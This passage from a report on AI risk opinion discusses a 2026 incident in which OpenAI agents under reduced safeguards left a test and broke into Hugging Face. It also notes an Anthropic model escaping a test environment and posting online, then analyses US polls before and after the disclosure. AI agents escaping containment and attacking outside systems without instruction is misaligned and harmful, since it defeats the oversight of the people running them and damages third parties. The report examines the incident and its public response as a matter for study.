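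OpenAI said the break-in should never have happened. Hugging Face apologised and tightened its security, but also stressed that its own AI had helped to detect the intruder. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly marvelled that the agents had carried out the break-in by themselves. He later asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence and for details of the break-in that others could study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

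Institutions mostly treated the break-in as a failure rather than as proof that the system worked. Hardly anyone in the Senate or the state governments argued that the limited damage was reassuring. This fits the experiments in which near misses with visible harm made people more careful, since the break-in had a named victim that had called in the police. But institutions disagreed about what had failed. OpenAI blamed its models' training as well as its safeguards, California blamed OpenAI, and Nvidia blamed restrictions that had kept defenders from using the best tools.

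Earlier incidents without such a victim had attracted much less attention. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that Anthropic's model Mythos had escaped a test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to, and that Anthropic disclosed this in April. The media and policymakers showed little reaction. An earlier hacking campaign, in which a human operator steered Anthropic's Claude, was largely forgotten within months. The July break-in may have drawn more attention because it had a corporate victim, but the larger number of agents, OpenAI's fame or the accumulation of earlier incidents may also explain the difference.

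### How much one incident can establish

The break-in shows that AI agents can leave a test and attack an outside company without a person directing them, but it does not show how often this will happen. Although about 58% of the agents on the message board joined the attack, that is not the chance that an agent working alone would do so. The agents shared discoveries and influenced one another's decisions, so the 700 attackers are closer to one observation than to 700. The agents were also working under reduced safeguards, often on impossible tasks.

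The case is also weak evidence about how governments respond to warning shots, because AI policy was already changing quickly and nobody can observe what governments would have done without the break-in. The best evidence that the incident changed behaviour comes from OpenAI, which knew its own systems best, was directly embarrassed and could act without anyone else's agreement. It is still too early to know whether OpenAI's new rules will last longer than the extra flood insurance that homeowners buy after a flood.

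Better investigations would make the next incident more informative. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to conduct investigations, which could take weeks or months, into whether particular training caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix it. If companies also allowed this after minor escapes, researchers could compare the incidents that made headlines with those that did not.

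## Polls on AI risk before and after the 2026 incident

The break-in at Hugging Face quickly changed what OpenAI, senators and state attorneys general were doing, but whether it changed public opinion is harder to tell. Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, but they rarely asked the same question both before and after 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI cover a single point in time, and that comparable figures over many years are rare.

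### Concern before the break-in

Since April 2023, the polling company YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In the first poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% in November 2023 and 36% in the late 2024 survey described in Nanji's *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) reported a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a survey that ended on 2 April 2026.

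Most of these surveys questioned about 1,100 people, which gives each one a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two such surveys is larger:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The rise from 36% to 43% is therefore probably real, but the rise from 43% to 45% could easily be due to chance. Before the break-in, concern had fallen by ten points and then regained nearly all of that loss.

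The fall fits the idea that uneventful experience with chatbots weakened the effect of the first warnings, but the recovery doesn't, because AI use kept growing during it. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool grew from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026.

The level of any one figure is easy to overinterpret. In April 2023, a quarter of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race. Concern also differs from how likely people think an event is. Some 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. When YouGov asked about human extinction in general, before naming any causes, 43% were concerned, but 66% later said they were concerned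 about nuclear weapons causing it. Anyone worried about extinction from nuclear weapons should be at least as worried about extinction from any cause. Naming a specific danger seems to raise the number, so changes in the answers to an unchanged question are more informative than the answers themselves.

Broader unease about AI rose sharply in 2023, without an accident on the scale of the July 2026 break-in to explain it. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports Pew Research Center surveys on how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and was 52% again in late June 2026. Although the overall share was the same in 2023 and 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50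 to 64.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. That rise was complete four months before the break-in, but a pollster who had asked only in April 2025 and September 2026 might have attributed it to the break-in.

### Thinking extinction likely without making it a priority

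In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of those polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

That leaves about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and made AI a top issue. They were roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27), while about 5% of everyone else made AI a top issue (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures approximate, but people who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a political priority.

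Barron and Yechiam's students showed a similar mismatch between belief and choice, but the voters' answers are easier to defend. A voter may expect extinction in the distant future, or believe no candidate would prevent it, and so give their two choices to problems an election could affect. Others may have said "likely" to express a general dislike of AI, without a probability in mind, and the poll can't separate these groups.

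Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical to voters until they see AI affecting their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. In the same polling, voters opposed bans on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are the most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. But that ruling took a legal right from millions of people, and voters knew which party to blame. An AI near miss usually has few victims, and neither American party is clearly associated with the issue.

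The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides better evidence for Jain's view. It reports interviews with largely the same people in February–March and June–July 2026, with the second round ending on 19 July, two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. Opinion therefore shifted on a local, visible issue but hardly at all on the long-term effects of AI.

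After the break-in, large majorities said they wanted AI kept safe, but this does not show that they had made it a priority. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, described in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Respondents could call every goal important, whereas The Argument's question made them choose two. Repeating that question would better test whether the break-in changed people's priorities.

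### The few comparisons that span July

Two pollsters each repeated a question after the disclosure that they had asked before it. Quinnipiac University Poll's second survey under the same title, published on 30 September, repeated its question about daily life. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares concern in 2023 with concern in September 2026.

| Question | Before | After |
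|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% in March 2026 | 53% in September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals (YouGov) | 42% in 2023 | 61% in September 2026 |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity: conservatives (YouGov) | 45% in 2023 | 44% in September 2026 |

The Quinnipiac surveys show no increase. They are the cleaner comparison because they were only six months apart, but someone could become more afraid of a catastrophe without expecting AI to harm their daily life.

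The increase among liberals is large, but it covers three years, and much of it may have come before July. Rutgers found that the parties had already been moving apart. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Party loyalty could explain this, since President Trump has championed AI and dismissed warnings about extinction. Conservatives could follow news of the break-in too, so if it had been the main cause of the increase among liberals, conservatives would probably have become at least somewhat more concerned.

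The Reuters/Ipsos series looks more like a reaction to events, but it is weak evidence. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society in September, up from 36% in August. Both surveys came after the disclosure. Each had a margin of error of 3 points, which makes the margin for the difference about 4 points, so opinion may not have changed between them. The September figure was the highest since the series began in March, which suggests some increase since the spring but doesn't show when it happened.

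Other polls from September had more striking results, but no earlier results to compare them with. A Quinnipiac University poll found 73% of Americans concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Its question differed from the one behind YouGov's 45% in April, so the large gap between the two figures is not a reliable measure of change. It is easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure" as an option, and 18% chose it, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Leaving out the undecided raises YouGov's figure from 45% to 54%, which removes about a third of the gap. People may also answer Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers differently from YouGov's online form.

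A Politico poll of 13–15 September illustrates the same problem. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Together they make up 63%, more than twice the 27% who told The Argument in June that extinction was likely, but a person who sees a "moderate" risk may well think extinction unlikely. Without that group the total is 37%, which still isn't directly comparable with the 27% because the two polls used different scales.

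CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The idea of uncontrolled AI was therefore familiar and worrying two months after the break-in, but people may have felt the same in June. But when Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, even though the summer's most famous incident was of the second kind.

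### Other news in the same weeks

Even if concern did rise between July and September, the break-in was only one of several possible causes. A simple comparison of two polls measures all of them together:

change in the poll = effect of the break-in + effect of other news + existing trend + sampling error

There was a lot of other AI news in September. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called for slower development of advanced AI, as did Elon Musk. A researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

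The timing points to these warnings at least as much as to the break-in. An immediate reaction to OpenAI's disclosure should have appeared in late July. YouGov polled Americans for The Economist on 25–27 July, days after the disclosure, and 63% said AI was advancing too quickly. The figure was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The wording may have differed, so the drop may not be real, but there is no sign of a jump. In October, 64% gave a similar answer in an AP-NORC poll.

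By late September, polls showed greater concern about AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* links its findings to a week of warnings about the technology.

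The effects of the break-in and the warnings are hard to separate, however, because the break-in may have helped prompt the warnings. OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot in late August. New details were still coming out in mid-September, including a report that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the main attack. If company leaders spoke out partly because of the break-in, and the public listened to them, then the incident affected opinion indirectly.

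Nearly everyone learned about the break-in from the news. It didn't destroy anyone's files at home or close any hospitals, so the public still knew AI risk only by description, though this description was more concrete than a forecast of extinction. Such news can still change behaviour, as Gallagher found with flood insurance. But polls from the summer of 2026 can't show how the public would react to an AI failure that harmed people directly.

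### Whether regular users are less worried

If safe experience reassures people, those who use AI every day should be less worried than those who never do. Survey results on this conflict, depending on the question.

| Survey | Question | Regular users | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 63% | 37% of people who never used AI |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Expect a negative effect on society | 27% | 47% of all adults |
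| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | Expect a negative impact on the country | 29% | 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month |
| Rutgers, July–August 2026 | Worried about AI | 48% | 50% of all adults |

AI users are much more hopeful than non-users about what AI will do for society, which makes sense if they find it useful. But they are not clearly less afraid of it. In 2023 users were considerably more likely to be concerned about extinction, and in 2026 daily users were about as likely as everyone else to say they were worried. People may learn about AI's benefits from using a chatbot to draft letters without learning anything about the risk of a catastrophe. If so, they are right to judge the two separately, like the two buttons in the laboratory experiments.

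But these comparisons can't show whether using AI changes how worried people are, because people choose whether to use it. In 2023 the users were early adopters, who were probably younger and more interested in AI than other people. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% versus 30%), so age alone could have made users look more worried.

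Political differences now skew the comparison in the other direction, making regular users look less concerned. In March 2026, 28% of very conservative Americans used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal ones, according to YouGov. It also found that 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned about extinction. If those rates hold for the very conservative and very liberal, and using AI has no effect on concern, then in a sample with equal numbers of each group, 51% of regular users would be concerned, compared with 53% of everyone else. Political differences alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one in the Rutgers survey.

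In the Annenberg surveys, the share of non-users who expected AI to harm the country rose from 46% to 54% between the two rounds, while the share among heavy users fell from 34% to 29%. Experience may have reassured users while non-users became more alarmed, or some people who had already turned against AI may have stopped using it. Non-users grew from 16% to 21% of adults between the rounds, and the share of heavy users shrank. Such movement between the groups would raise the figure for non-users and lower it for heavy users even if nobody changed their mind between the surveys.

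The evidence is firmer that using AI makes people more confident in their own understanding of it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. Yet when researchers asked them to judge 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right on average and adults as a whole got 48%. Self-selection may explain part of the difference in confidence, but the scores are not evidence that daily users have more expertise. People who feel experienced but know no more than others may be harder to persuade with a warning about systems they have never used.

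### Surveys that could isolate the effect

Researchers could learn much more from interviewing the same people shortly before and shortly after an event that nobody expected. Such a *panel* shows who changed their mind, and differences between the people in two separate samples no longer matter. It also measures change more precisely. If *s* is the spread of people's answers, *r* the correlation between each person's two answers and *n* the number of people, then

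standard error of the average change = *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*)

With two separate samples of the same size, *r* is zero. In the Annenberg panel, *r* was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country, which makes the standard error 40% smaller than it would be with separate samples.

The Annenberg researchers were well placed to use this design because they had interviewed 1,241 people twice, finishing the second round just before the disclosure. A third round in the last week of July could have shown how many of those people had become more worried, and the first two rounds would have shown how much their answers normally shifted without a major incident. A round in the autumn would still be useful, but it would combine the effects of the break-in and the September warnings.

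The Rutgers survey could provide a second comparison of opinion before and after the incident, because its interviews ran from 5 July to 1 August. If people responded at a steady rate, about 2,900 responded before 21 July and 2,200 from that day on. With groups of that size, a difference of about 3 points would be unlikely to arise by chance, although weighting the answers would make the test somewhat less sensitive. The interviews also ended before the September warnings.

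This comparison assumes that early and late respondents are otherwise alike, which may be wrong. The survey filled quotas from online volunteers, so the people who answered last may have belonged to groups that were harder to recruit. Researchers could check by comparing the two groups' age, politics and AI use, and by repeating the analysis with a made-up disclosure date in early July. If answers before and after that date also differed, something other than the break-in would be responsible. Some earlier respondents may also have heard about the intrusion from Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July, which would make the measured effect of OpenAI's disclosure too small.

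To find out whether using AI reassures people, researchers would need something other than people's own choice to influence who uses it. They could offer a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users a free subscription and some training, then compare the worries of both halves months later, including those who never took up the offer. Employers could provide a cheaper test. Nearly a third of American workers surveyed by Rutgers said their job required them to use AI, and a company that introduces such a rule in one office before another creates two groups that the workers did not choose. Either way, researchers should ask about extinction separately from jobs and everyday usefulness, since users and non-users differ much more on some of these questions than on others.
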